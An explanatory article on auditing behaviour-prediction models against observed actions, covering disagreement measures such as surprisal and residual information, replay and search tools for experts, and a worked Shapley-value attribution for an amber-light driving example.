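# How domain experts use feature-importance and replay views to audit a behaviour-prediction model's disagreements with observed actions

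## What counts as a disagreement between a behaviour model and an observed action?

A behaviour model is a computer model that estimates what a person, an animal or an artificial agent will do next. It uses the current situation and recent history to assign a probability to each available action, or to predict a path the agent may follow. Researchers build such models for drivers, pedestrians and chess players, among others. Anyone with a recording of what the agent did next can check the estimate against it.

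When a model's prediction differs from the observed action, domain experts can help judge the model. They may watch a replay of the moment or study a feature-importance view, which shows how much each input contributed to the prediction (often as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs). A structured inspection of this kind is called an audit. It needs a definition of disagreement, and several are in use.

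Suppose a car approaches a traffic light that has just turned amber. A behaviour model gives "stop" a probability of 0.70 and "continue" a probability of 0.30. The driver continues. The predicted action is the one with the highest probability, "stop", and the observed action is "continue".

### What the model estimates

Developers commonly train behaviour models by imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define this as acquiring a policy by observing proficient agents. A policy is a rule that turns situations into actions or into probabilities over actions. The imitation learning literature calls the imitated agent "the expert", a separate role from the domain expert who later inspects the model.

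The simplest and most widely used form is behaviour cloning, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe as ordinary supervised learning. The developer collects recorded pairs of situations and actions, has the model predict each action, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. For a choice among separate actions, the error is typically the cross-entropy, which at each recorded moment is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action taken.

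The recording contains only that action, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call a "hard label". The log of the amber light says "continue" and doesn't show how close the driver came to braking. The 0.70 therefore reflects many other approaches to amber lights that the model treats as similar, most of which ended in a stop. Behaviour cloning also doesn't recover the reasons for an action. It only reproduces behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, is designed to infer the goals that would explain it.

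A behaviour model receives only what came before the action, so it can assign good probabilities even when the less likely action happens. A classifier that labels behaviour already seen is different. It receives the footage of the car crossing the line and should output "continued". If it outputs "stopped", it is wrong about what the footage shows. This distinction weakens if the behaviour model's input runs a fraction of a second too long, because the brake lights may already be on, and predicting a stop is then mostly recognising one that has begun.

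The model also differs from the driver's own decision policy. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 driver models within one mathematical framework. In this framework, each driver has a physical state, such as position and speed, and an internal state, which includes goals, habits and a mental picture of the surroundings. The driver's actions come from the internal state, which nobody outside can observe, so a model has to work from the history of what an observer could see. The driver at the amber light may have decided two seconds earlier, in which case the 0.30 describes the observer's information rather than any hesitation in the driver.

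### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest method is to count a disagreement whenever the predicted action differs from the observed one. Chess researchers use it routinely because game records show which move the human chose in every position. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their largest model of human play predicts the actual move 57.1% of the time, more often than any earlier system in their comparison. It therefore disagrees with the players on about 43% of moves. The count depends heavily on how strict the match has to be. Kumar (2026) reports in *Otter* that a smaller chess model ranks the human's move first in 55.23% of positions and among its top five in 90.95%. Counting a disagreement only when the human's move is outside the top five therefore lowers the rate from about 45% to about 9%.

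Matching also throws the probabilities away. A driver who continues when "stop" had 0.51 counts the same as one who continues when "stop" had 0.99. Surprisal keeps the difference. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed action:

S = −ln p(observed action)

Surprisal calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For the driver who continues, S = −ln 0.30 = 1.20 nats. If the model had given "continue" a probability of 0.01, the surprisal would have been 4.6 nats. Behaviour cloning trains a model to reduce this same quantity, so a high value marks a moment that the model fits badly. The average over many moments can also be used to compare models. In 2024, *Centaur* reported an average surprisal of 0.44 for a fine-tuned language model on human choices in psychology experiments, against 0.56 for the specialised cognitive models. These averages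 correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.57 for the choices people actually made.

Surprisal is above zero even when the most likely thing happens, a drawback that Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) found when they applied it to road traffic at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. Suppose a chess position has so many reasonable moves that the model gives its top-ranked move a probability of only 0.15, and the player chooses that move. The surprisal is 1.90 nats, higher than in the amber light example, even though the model's best guess was right. Such cases are not rare. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) tracks surprisal move by move and links a loss of certainty to the larger number of viable moves in the middle game.

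Dinparastdjadid and colleagues proposed a measure called residual information, which is the natural logarithm of the top-ranked action's probability divided by the observed action's probability. It is zero when the observed action is the one the model ranked highest. If the top-ranked action at an amber light has a probability of 0.70 and the observed action has a probability of 0.30, residual information is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 nats.

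| | Driver stops | Driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the model | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Observed action ranked first | yes | no |
| Surprisal | 0.36 nats | 1.20 nats |
| Residual information | 0 | 0.85 nats |

Residual information has a second advantage when the model predicts positions rather than a choice between named actions. To compute surprisal for a position, an analyst has to divide the road into small cells and find the probability of the cell where the car ended up. As the cells shrink, that probability falls towards zero and the surprisal grows without limit. Residual information uses the ratio of two probabilities, which approaches a fixed value. Waymo's researchers demonstrated their measures on only two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a turn, so the case for residual information rests more on the algebra than on field experience.

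Disagreement between predicted and observed paths is usually measured by distance. The standard measures, listed by Rahmani and colleagues, are average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast, and final displacement error, which is the distance at its end. If the model predicts a single path that stops at the line and the driver crosses the junction, both errors are large, even though stopping would also have been acceptable. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that such scores often penalise valid alternatives.

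Many models therefore predict several paths, and the evaluator scores only the one closest to what the driver did. But a model that predicts one stopping path and one continuing path can then score an error near zero whatever the driver does, and the probabilities it gave to stopping (0.70) and continuing (0.30) do not affect the score. One benchmark corrects this by adding (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the closest path. This would add 0.49 to the model's error for the amber-light driver and 0.09 for a driver who stopped.

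Whether a moment counts as a disagreement depends partly on the analyst's choice of measure. Here, a disagreement is a moment when the predicted action differs from the observed one, or when the observed action had a low probability. The amber light example meets the first criterion, but meets the second only mildly.

### One step from the record, or many steps alone

All of these comparisons can use the recording in two ways. In one-step prediction, the model receives the recorded history for every prediction, so its errors don't affect its next input. For example, if the model predicts "stop" but the driver continues, the model's next prediction uses the car's true position, which is now inside the junction.

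In free-running prediction, the model's output becomes its next input. A simulated car that brakes for the amber light is standing at the line three seconds later, while the real car is already across the junction. Their actions at that point are responses to different situations. Driving researchers call the check against recordings "open-loop" and a run in which the surroundings respond "closed-loop", but *Centaur* uses "open-loop" for simulations that feed the model's own responses back in.

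Errors can compound in a free run, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic explanation. Suppose a model errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator met. One mistake can take it into situations that its training data never covered, where it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and lead to up to T mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors had no effect on later steps.

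How fast an imitator's error grows over successive steps depends on the kind of action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for discrete choices, such as chess moves, the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and a suitable training loss can sometimes remove this growth. For continuous actions, such as steering, they proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially, even in a system that is stable by itself.

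Recent experiments are consistent with this account. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Autonomous Systems*, Wolter and Gomaa (2025) trained a small model on data from 30 people diagnosing faults in a simulated cleaning robot. They added each predicted step to the sequence before predicting the next. Accuracy fell markedly after the fourth step, under a lenient rule that counted a predicted step as correct if the person took it at any point. But the model could also make a correct prediction immediately after a wrong one, which fits the milder theory for discrete actions.

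Steering is a harsher test, as *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found for turns at junctions. Four of the driving models succeeded on 86–95% of turns when they planned from recorded states, but on only 9–68% when they drove the car themselves in simulators built from real driving logs, even under a more relaxed rule. The researchers could observe the drift directly for one model, whose plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of junction frames when it started from logged positions, and on 12% when it started from positions it had reached itself. Turning the car by just 4° at the junction entry made three of the models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

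A good one-step record is therefore weak evidence about free running, though not worthless. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that earlier work found no reliable link between displacement errors and closed-loop driving scores. A composite score that also covers safety and progress predicted those scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but across only eight methods. One-step prediction is the natural setting for auditing individual disagreements, because the model and the agent face the same situation at every moment inspected.

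### How many disagreements to expect

A model can disagree with an observed action without being in error. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, so a calibrated model that predicts actions at that probability will disagree with the observed action about 30% of the time.

If a perfectly calibrated model gives "stop" a probability of 0.70 at each of 1,000 amber-light moments, drivers will stop in about 700 of them and continue in about 300. The predicted action is "stop" every time, so about 300 observed actions count as disagreements even though the model's probabilities are correct. A single disagreement therefore can't show that 0.70 was wrong, but the total can point to a fault. If the moments are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(1,000 × 0.70 × 0.30), or about 14, so a count of 400 would suggest that the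 probabilities are wrong. A count of 200 would too, even though the predicted action would then match the observed one more often.

The same holds for the 43% of chess moves. A calibrated model's miss rate should equal one minus the average probability it gives its top-ranked move, so calibration can't be judged from the miss rate alone. Monroe and colleagues separate the uncertainty inherent in the task from the part that a better model could remove. Accuracy appears to level off at around 50% at low and intermediate ratings, and they suspect that play there is too inconsistent to predict much better.

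More information can reduce some of the uncertainty. Monroe and colleagues raised the accuracy of their smallest main model from 54.0% to 55.4% by adding the seven preceding positions. Kumar found a larger effect, 5.24 percentage points from the last 20 moves and another 2.38 from the clock. Both found that added information helped, but the sizes of the gains are hard to compare because Monroe and colleagues studied a different kind of game and left out positions in which players were short of time. A model with a richer history might likewise separate amber-light drivers who had already eased off from those who had not. It could be just as well calibrated as the first model and disagree with observed actions less often. The number of disagreements doesn't show whether a given one comes from the model, the data or the agent.

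### The people who inspect them

A domain expert is someone who knows the behaviour but did not develop the model, such as a coach, a clinician, an air traffic controller or a field biologist. For the amber light, the expert might be a driving instructor, who knows which actions were open to the driver and that braking hard with a van close behind can be the worse choice. Developers know the inputs, the training data and the loss function, but may know little about the behaviour.

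Domain knowledge also helps determine which moments to count. Chess benchmarks commonly leave out the opening moves and moves made in severe time trouble because, as *UniMaia* (2026) explains, preparation and time scrambles add noise. A coach would know this, but might still want to include those moves to study how a pupil behaves under pressure.

The expert's tools come from visual analytics, originally defined as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces" (*Model Literacy*, 2026). In practice, it combines computation with displays that the user can search, filter and question. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes its purpose as supporting human reasoning and decisions. For example, the computer might calculate the surprisal of every amber-light approach in a month of recordings, and the instructor would then pick out the high values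 and look at what happened.

This division of labour assumes that the expert can read the display. Unlike a chart of speed against time, a chart of surprisal makes sense only to someone who knows what the model computes. *Model Literacy* reports that participants who did better on questions about the underlying model also did better on the full analysis task. General ability might explain part of this association, but it is still a reason not to blame the screen design for every misreading.

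The other difficulty is the number of disagreements. *Optimizing Visual Analytics Workflows* (2026) describes a project in which scholars of eighteenth-century literature used machine learning to find similar passages across texts. Although they had experience with such models, the number of false positives delayed them, because they had to remove these before they could study the real matches. An instructor with 300 amber-light disagreements, most or all of them expected from a 0.70 prediction, would face much the same problem.

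## How do experts find and replay the moments that matter?

To narrow down the recording, software first scores every time step, merges neighbouring mismatches into episodes, and ranks or groups the episodes. An instructor then opens one and plays it with the model's predictions shown alongside the scene.

### From a long recording to a short list

Scoring every time step by surprisal, residual information or some other measure produces a curve whose peaks are candidates for replay. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues drew such curves for their two traffic events, scoring sideways and lengthwise movement separately so that a peak also indicates what kind of manoeuvre was unexpected.

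The analyst has to choose how old a prediction should be when the software scores it. To score a car's position at time t, the Waymo researchers used the forecast made at t − h. They set h, the "history window", to one second for surprisal and residual information. When they varied h for another measure, longer windows produced higher peaks that began earlier. The choice also matters in the amber-light example, where the 0.30 for "continue" comes from just after the light changed. A second later, with the car still at full speed, the same model would probably give "continue" a much higher probability, and a score based on that later forecast could miss the disagreement.

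*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that there is no universal formula for surprise, so it evaluates a family of measures against human preferences. An instructor could check a score in a similar way by watching the 20 highest-scoring moments and counting how many were worth watching.

Merging mismatches is necessary because one mistaken forecast usually lasts for many time steps. If the software scores ten steps a second and the model expects braking for 1.5 seconds while the driver carries on, the list gains 15 entries for one event. The software can join mismatches that are closer together than a chosen gap, but the right gap depends on the setting. In the motorway recordings in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), errors mostly stayed low, with occasional high-error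 episodes at lane changes and merges. At urban junctions, errors switched between high and low far more often, so a gap that works on the motorway might combine two separate events at a junction. The number of road users and their speeds did not reliably predict when the errors would switch, so an analyst can't find these episodes just by filtering for busy scenes.

Ranking moments by surprisal puts the least expected ones at the top, so the amber-light driver would come well down the list. Ranking them by danger gives a different list. *ScenarioCharacterization* (2026), a toolkit for recorded traffic, colours road users from green to red according to how critical their situation is. But a driver can come close to a crash while doing exactly what the model predicted, so criticality does not measure disagreement.

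The analyst also has to decide how many weak candidates to keep. *FOOTPASS* (2025), a dataset of actions in football matches, uses a low confidence threshold because annotators can discard a false alarm faster than they can search the video for an event the software missed. For the same reason, a longer list is better in an audit, as long as the expert can get through it. Whatever the threshold, the analyst can't use a list of candidates selected for their high scores to estimate how often the model fails.

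### Grouping cases by explanation

Grouping cases can reveal a pattern that no single case would. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that groups hospital patients by the inputs behind each prediction. The model used the medication ordered in an emergency department to predict whether a patient would be admitted. The tool compares predictions with recorded outcomes, as an audit of a behaviour model does, but it has no replay because each patient is a single row of data.

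The user begins with the overall errors, shown as a histogram of prediction scores and a table of right and wrong predictions. The next screen groups patients who share an explanation, a set of medications whose removal from the record would flip the prediction. To find this set, the software removes one medication at a time, always the one that changes the score most. The screen also shows how many errors each group contains, and the user can open a group to read the individual records.

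In the first dataset, which covered 5,980 patients, the most common explanation for a prediction was sodium chloride, the salt solution in a drip. The group of patients with this explanation contained many errors. Their records showed that the model predicted discharge when the drip was the only treatment and admission when it came with other drugs. Another group with many errors had received a contrast medium for a scan. The data didn't include the scan results, so retraining on the same inputs was unlikely to help.

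The team then collected a larger dataset that included final diagnoses, which raised the model's AUC from 0.68 to 0.88. (AUC measures how well a model ranks admitted patients above the others; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But almost all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses, which doctors make at the same time as they decide on admission. The model had become little more than a lookup table of admission rates. The team judged the model based on medication alone to be more useful, though they would have chosen the other one if judging by AUC. The doctor and the machine learning specialist were also co-authors, so the case study demonstrates the method but doesn't test it on outsiders.

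### What appears on the screen

When an expert opens an episode, the display usually shows several linked views, and selecting a moment in one moves the others to the same moment.

- **Timeline:** This places the moment within the whole recording. It might show that the amber-light disagreement was the only one in an hour, or the fifth in ten minutes.
- **Map or video:** This shows the scene. A map contains only what the recording system detected, while a video may also show a pedestrian at the kerb whom the model had no information about.
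- **Probability trace:** This is a curve of the model's probabilities over time. It shows whether the 0.70 for "stop" was steady or had just fallen from a higher value.
- **Feature panel:** This is the feature-importance view for the selected moment.

SimBA, a program for classifying animal behaviour in video, has a simple version of the synchronised display. It shows the video on the left and a curve of the classifier's probability for one behaviour, such as attack, on the right. A red line marks the current frame, and double-clicking the curve moves the video to that point. A biologist can jump to a peak and see whether the animals are fighting. SimBA can also produce a validation video with the predicted behaviour and its probability written on each frame, and add a chart of when each behaviour occurred. Its documentation recommends doing this with a video that wasn't in the training data.

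SimBA labels behaviour already visible in the video, so it neither predicts the next action nor inspects an artificial agent's policy. The biologist compares its labels with the video, and a mismatch suggests a wrong label. The same layout would work for a behaviour-prediction model, but each forecast has two times, the time the model made it and the time it refers to. If the designer plots a one-second forecast at the wrong one, the model will seem a second early or late throughout the replay.

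*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) presents a more elaborate display for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An abstract map shows each game state as a dot, with similar states close together and lines connecting states that followed one another. A linked timeline plots the reward. For any selected step, the user can see the game screen, the probability of each action, and how much each input contributed to the chosen action. The probabilities come from the agent that is acting, so the display doesn't compare a separate model's forecast with an observed action.

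Eight machine learning specialists tried VISITOR on Atari games over two rounds. In the first round, they gave it an average of 6 out of 7 for analysing a single agent. They navigated with the reward curve but often neglected the abstract map. The map was hard to interpret without a detailed explanation, and would probably be harder for a coach or clinician.

*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) simplified such a map for people without this expertise by keeping only the main states and adding a strip of pictures in chronological order. Nine people used either this view or full animations to work out which of six agents' trajectories matched a clip. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two views, but nine people are too few to show that they are equally good.

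### How much to show, and when a prediction is late

Some disagreements make sense only when viewed with the events before and after them. *LightEMMA* (2025), an evaluation of driving by models that process both images and text, describes a car going straight ahead while the predicted path bends sharply right. The preceding seconds show why the models made this error. The car had just turned right at a junction, and they projected the turn forward. They began predicting straight paths again shortly after the car straightened up.

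A replay should therefore start no later than the earliest input the model received. At the amber light, it should start before the light changes, so that the instructor can see the car's speed and any van close behind. It should continue until the car clears the junction, because a driver who seems to be driving through might only be braking late.

*Evaluating Replay Techniques for Asynchronous Task Handover in Immersive Analytics* (2026), which studied how people take over a colleague's analysis by replaying it, warns that long replays are mentally tiring. It suggests that future systems cut unneeded segments and let viewers mark important points. Cutting is riskier in an audit of behaviour, because a stretch in which nothing seems to happen may show the driver hesitating.

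A prediction can also have the right action but the wrong timing. Suppose another driver stops at the light, but the model predicts that braking will start 0.8 seconds earlier than it does. At ten steps a second, this produces eight mismatched steps, which merge into one episode. If the analyst accepts predictions up to one second early or late, this episode no longer counts as a disagreement. The case of the driver who continued still does, because the predicted stop never happened.

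*SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results* (Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which models received 30 seconds of football match footage and predicted the actions with the ball in the next five seconds. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses actions or predicts ones that don't happen. The table gives the winner's results.

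| Time tolerance | Winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.02 |
| 2 seconds | 18.18 |
| 5 seconds | 30.18 |
| Unlimited | 31.78 |

Much of the apparent failure at one second therefore comes from timing. But the score is still low with no time limit, so the winner often got the action itself wrong.

"A tolerance of one second" is ambiguous. *SoccerTrack v2* (2025) found that in SoccerNet's scoring code for a related task, it means a window one second wide, so a prediction can be off by at most half a second. This and two other scoring details together change the result by a factor of two to four. An audit should state its tolerance as the number of seconds allowed on either side.

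With a wide window, a badly timed prediction may match the next pass by luck, because passes are so frequent in football. The window also needn't be symmetrical. A nurse who wants warning before a patient tries to get out of bed might welcome a prediction ten seconds early but have no use for one that is a second late.

### Predicting before watching

An instructor who has already seen the car cross the line will struggle to judge whether it was reasonable to expect a stop. Knowing an outcome makes it seem more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The instructor might see the car's steady speed as an obvious sign that it wouldn't stop and fault the model's prediction, even though many drivers at that speed go on to brake.

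The remedy is to pause the replay before the action, hide the model's forecast, and ask the expert to write down what they expect to happen next. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, built such a step into a tool for people who know a game but not the AI that plays it. They adapted the after-action review, a US Army procedure from the 1970s in which reviewers state, in order, what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, and why.

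The game, built with the StarCraft 2 engine, has two AI players who send troops down two lanes to destroy each other's bases. They choose what to buy every 30 seconds, up to 40 times. The review has three levels:

- **Episode:** The expert looks at charts of the whole game, including the health of the bases, the troops in each lane and the agent's predicted chances of winning. The expert then notes which decisions deserve a closer look.
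- **Decision:** The expert predicts the agent's choice on a form, plays the replay, and describes what the agent did and why it might have done so.
- **Explanation:** The expert explores a tree of the actions the agent considered and the future it predicted for each. Most branches start out collapsed, to keep the tree readable.

The tool is mainly for inspecting an agent's own policy. But the agent also forecasts its opponent's purchases, and a summary of each decision shows that forecast beside the real purchase, so users can compare the two much as they would when auditing a behaviour model. Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user and a real trained agent. The agent forecast that its opponent would buy a single Immortal, one of the three troop types, but the opponent bought nine Marines. The user then predicted that the agent would defend the lower lane, but it bought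 troops for the upper one. At a later decision, the tree contained two options that differed by one Marine, the weakest type. The agent estimated a 98.7% chance of winning for one and 0.5% for the other, which led the user to suspect a fault in how it predicts the next state of the game. The example demonstrates the tool but doesn't test it, although the group had tried earlier versions with users.

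The summary also lets users compare the forecast with the outcome without watching the replay. This saves time, but it reveals the outcome to anyone who opens the summary before making a prediction. An instructor who knows that every clip shows a disagreement can also guess that the driver took the less likely action, so the list should include some clips in which the driver did what the model predicted.

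An instructor who has written down a prediction can compare it with the model's. If the instructor also wrote "stop", it's harder to call the model's 0.70 for "stop" an obvious blunder afterwards. If the instructor wrote "continue" because of a van close behind, the next step is to check whether the model had any information about the van.

### Clips chosen by software or found by the user

Experts can search for moments themselves instead of relying on a ranked list. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) compared the two approaches for people inspecting an agent's own policy in a simulated highway game.

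The automatic method was a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which selects the situations where the agent's choice of action most affects its expected reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that HIGHLIGHTS builds a sequence around each important state to provide context. The experiment's version also favours variety.

With ASQ-IT, users fill in menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The software searches a library of recordings for matches. For example, users might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. A driving instructor could ask for approaches that start with an amber light and end beyond the line, with no braking in between. Users can only search for things that a domain expert has defined in advance. In a separate usability test, some participants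 wanted to specify speed and distance, which the menus didn't include.

In the main experiment, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the event that triggered a change in the agent's behaviour. In the version used for the last two tasks, the agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car beside it, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students searched with ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. After a warm-up task with four possible triggers, they watched two videos of the fault and proposed explanations. They then tested these explanations with their system and gave a final answer. Amitai and colleagues awarded 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for naming it among several guesses, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one.

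| | ASQ-IT (search) | HIGHLIGHTS (automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 5 |
| Average score after two videos | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Participants whose final answer was the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched in the final task | 30 | 47 |

The searchers scored lower than the HIGHLIGHTS users at first but higher by the end. Six of the eight searchers revised their first explanation, and four of those six improved their score. Only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users revised hers, and her score fell. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The scoring also exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline, because the final answer had to be a single explanation, which couldn't earn 2 points.

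The interviews give a clearer reason to offer search, because HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't look up a case that would contradict their idea. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence." They also complained that clips lacked the lead-up, since the method favoured moments close to a crash and often left out the trigger. Clips selected by peak surprisal could have the same problem if they start too late.

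Automatic selection can work well when the question is known in advance. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to judge whether an update had improved an agent in a simple grid game. Some saw the old and new versions side by side in the situation where their scores differed most. They judged the update more accurately than people who saw a random situation, the one they had just given feedback on, or no demonstration. The benefit was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. However, the software could find that situation because the game had a known scoring rule, which everyday driving lacks.

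*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of automatic flags combined with free exploration, with 68 students. Half used a tool that marked crashes and near-crashes on a map of a driving game and let them filter these and open the full replay. The others had only plain replays. When the researchers supplied the situations, the tool's users classified more of them correctly, but no difference was statistically significant. When the students had to find examples themselves within 30 minutes, the tool's users found about 15% more correct ones and explained them better, and these differences were significant. The tool also displayed speeds and intended movements, so the flags may not account for all of the improvement.

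Amitai and colleagues likewise suggest starting with automatic clips and then searching. An instructor might notice a van close behind in two of the highest-ranked amber-light clips, then search for every amber light with a van close behind, including those where the model predicted the driver's action correctly.

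## What does a feature-importance view say about a disagreement?

A replay shows what the driver did and what the model forecast, while a feature-importance view scores the inputs that led to the forecast. Suppose the amber-light model has three inputs: the car is a short distance from the line (D), its speed is high (V), and the car in front is braking (L). Given all three, the model predicts "stop" with probability 0.70.

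### Dividing 0.70 among three inputs

Scoring each input by removing it alone gives the wrong total, because an input's effect depends on which others are already known. Without L, the probability of "stop" falls from 0.70 to 0.30, so L would score +0.40. Without D it rises to 0.78, and without V to 0.75, so they would score −0.08 and −0.05. These scores add up to +0.27, but the inputs together raise the probability by only 0.20, from 0.50 with no inputs to 0.70 with all three.

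Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all the possibilities. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority, so each gets a third of the credit for passing a vote.

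For a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is what they divide. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, the number in C is |C|, and v(C) is the prediction when only the inputs in C are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of C come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when i is added to C.

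| Known inputs | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 |
| V | 0.45 |
| L | 0.80 |
| D and V | 0.30 |
| D and L | 0.75 |
| V and L | 0.78 |
| D, V and L | 0.70 |

Three inputs can be added in six orders. In the order D, V, L, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.40, then 0.30, then 0.70, so the changes are −0.10, −0.10 and +0.40.

| Order | Change from D | Change from V | Change from L |
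|---|---|---|---|
| D, V, L | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| D, L, V | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| V, D, L | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| V, L, D | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| L, D, V | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| L, V, D | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.093 | −0.053 | +0.347 |

The three averages add up to +0.20, the full difference between 0.50 and 0.70, as Shapley values always do. Shapley values also give equal scores to inputs that contribute equally, and zero to an input that never changes the prediction. If two models are combined in a weighted average, their scores combine with the same weights. No other way of dividing the prediction satisfies all of these conditions.

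Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in values for the missing inputs to calculate v(C). It can take these values from any recorded cases, or only from cases that match the known inputs, and then average the resulting predictions. With either method, the 0.50 is the model's average prediction over the recorded cases. The two methods can give different scores when inputs are related, as speed and distance often are.

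With many inputs there are too many combinations to try, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) reserves the name "SHAP values" for such estimates. A small sample can sometimes give values close to the exact ones. For example, using only the order D, V, L and its reverse would give −0.09, −0.06 and +0.35 for the amber light.

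### Choosing what to explain

The calculation above explains the predicted action, "stop". It could also explain the observed action, "continue", or the gap between the two probabilities. With only two actions, the choice hardly matters, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount.

| Explained output | No inputs | All inputs | L | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
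| Probability of "stop" | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.347 | −0.093 | −0.053 |
| Probability of "continue" | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.347 | +0.093 | +0.053 |
| "Stop" minus "continue" | 0 | 0.40 | +0.693 | −0.187 | −0.107 |
| Surprisal of "continue", in nats | 0.693 | 1.204 | +0.886 | −0.242 | −0.134 |

With more than two actions, each action needs its own set of scores. Suppose a different model distinguishes "brake gently", "brake hard" and "continue". If the lead car adds 0.30 to the probability of "brake gently" and 0.05 to that of "brake hard", it must lower that of "continue" by 0.35, because the probabilities add up to 1. An input can also raise the probabilities of both the predicted and the observed action while lowering that of a third. A view of the predicted action alone would then give that input a high score, even if it did little to put the predicted action ahead of the observed one. The gap between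 the two is therefore usually the better output to explain in a disagreement. The extra sets of scores need not take much more computation, since one run of the model normally gives the probabilities of all the actions.

For steering, which has no list of separate actions, Beechey and colleagues suggest explaining the average action, in this case the expected steering angle.

The first three rows of the table would be the same if the driver had stopped, because they explain only the forecast. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains the error instead. It calculates Shapley values for the squared difference between a forecast and what then happened, so a score indicates whether an input made the forecast better or worse. The last row of the table applies the same idea to surprisal. Information about the lead car made the driver's action 0.886 nats more surprising to the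 model, but would have made stopping less surprising. These scores can be calculated only after the event, which is not a problem in an audit. A positive score does not prove a fault, because a useful input will sometimes make a forecast worse.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An artificial agent offers further outputs to explain, and a display can easily mix them up. Beechey and colleagues separate three:

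- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent takes an action.
- **Outcome:** the reward the agent can expect as a result of what it does.
- **Prediction:** an estimate of that reward, made by the agent or by an observer.

"Prediction" here means an estimate of reward, not of the next action. When a behaviour model gives an action a probability of 0.70, the feature-importance scores explain the model's estimate of the driver, not the driver's own decision policy, which nobody can query. The scores resemble a behaviour explanation because they concern an action's probability.

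Beechey and colleagues show the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right, although the left route to the destination is equally long. At the second junction, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 on arrival, so its expected score is 8 points at the first junction and 9 at the second.

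| What is explained at the first junction | Score for direction | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: expected reward | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated reward | −0.25 | −0.25 |

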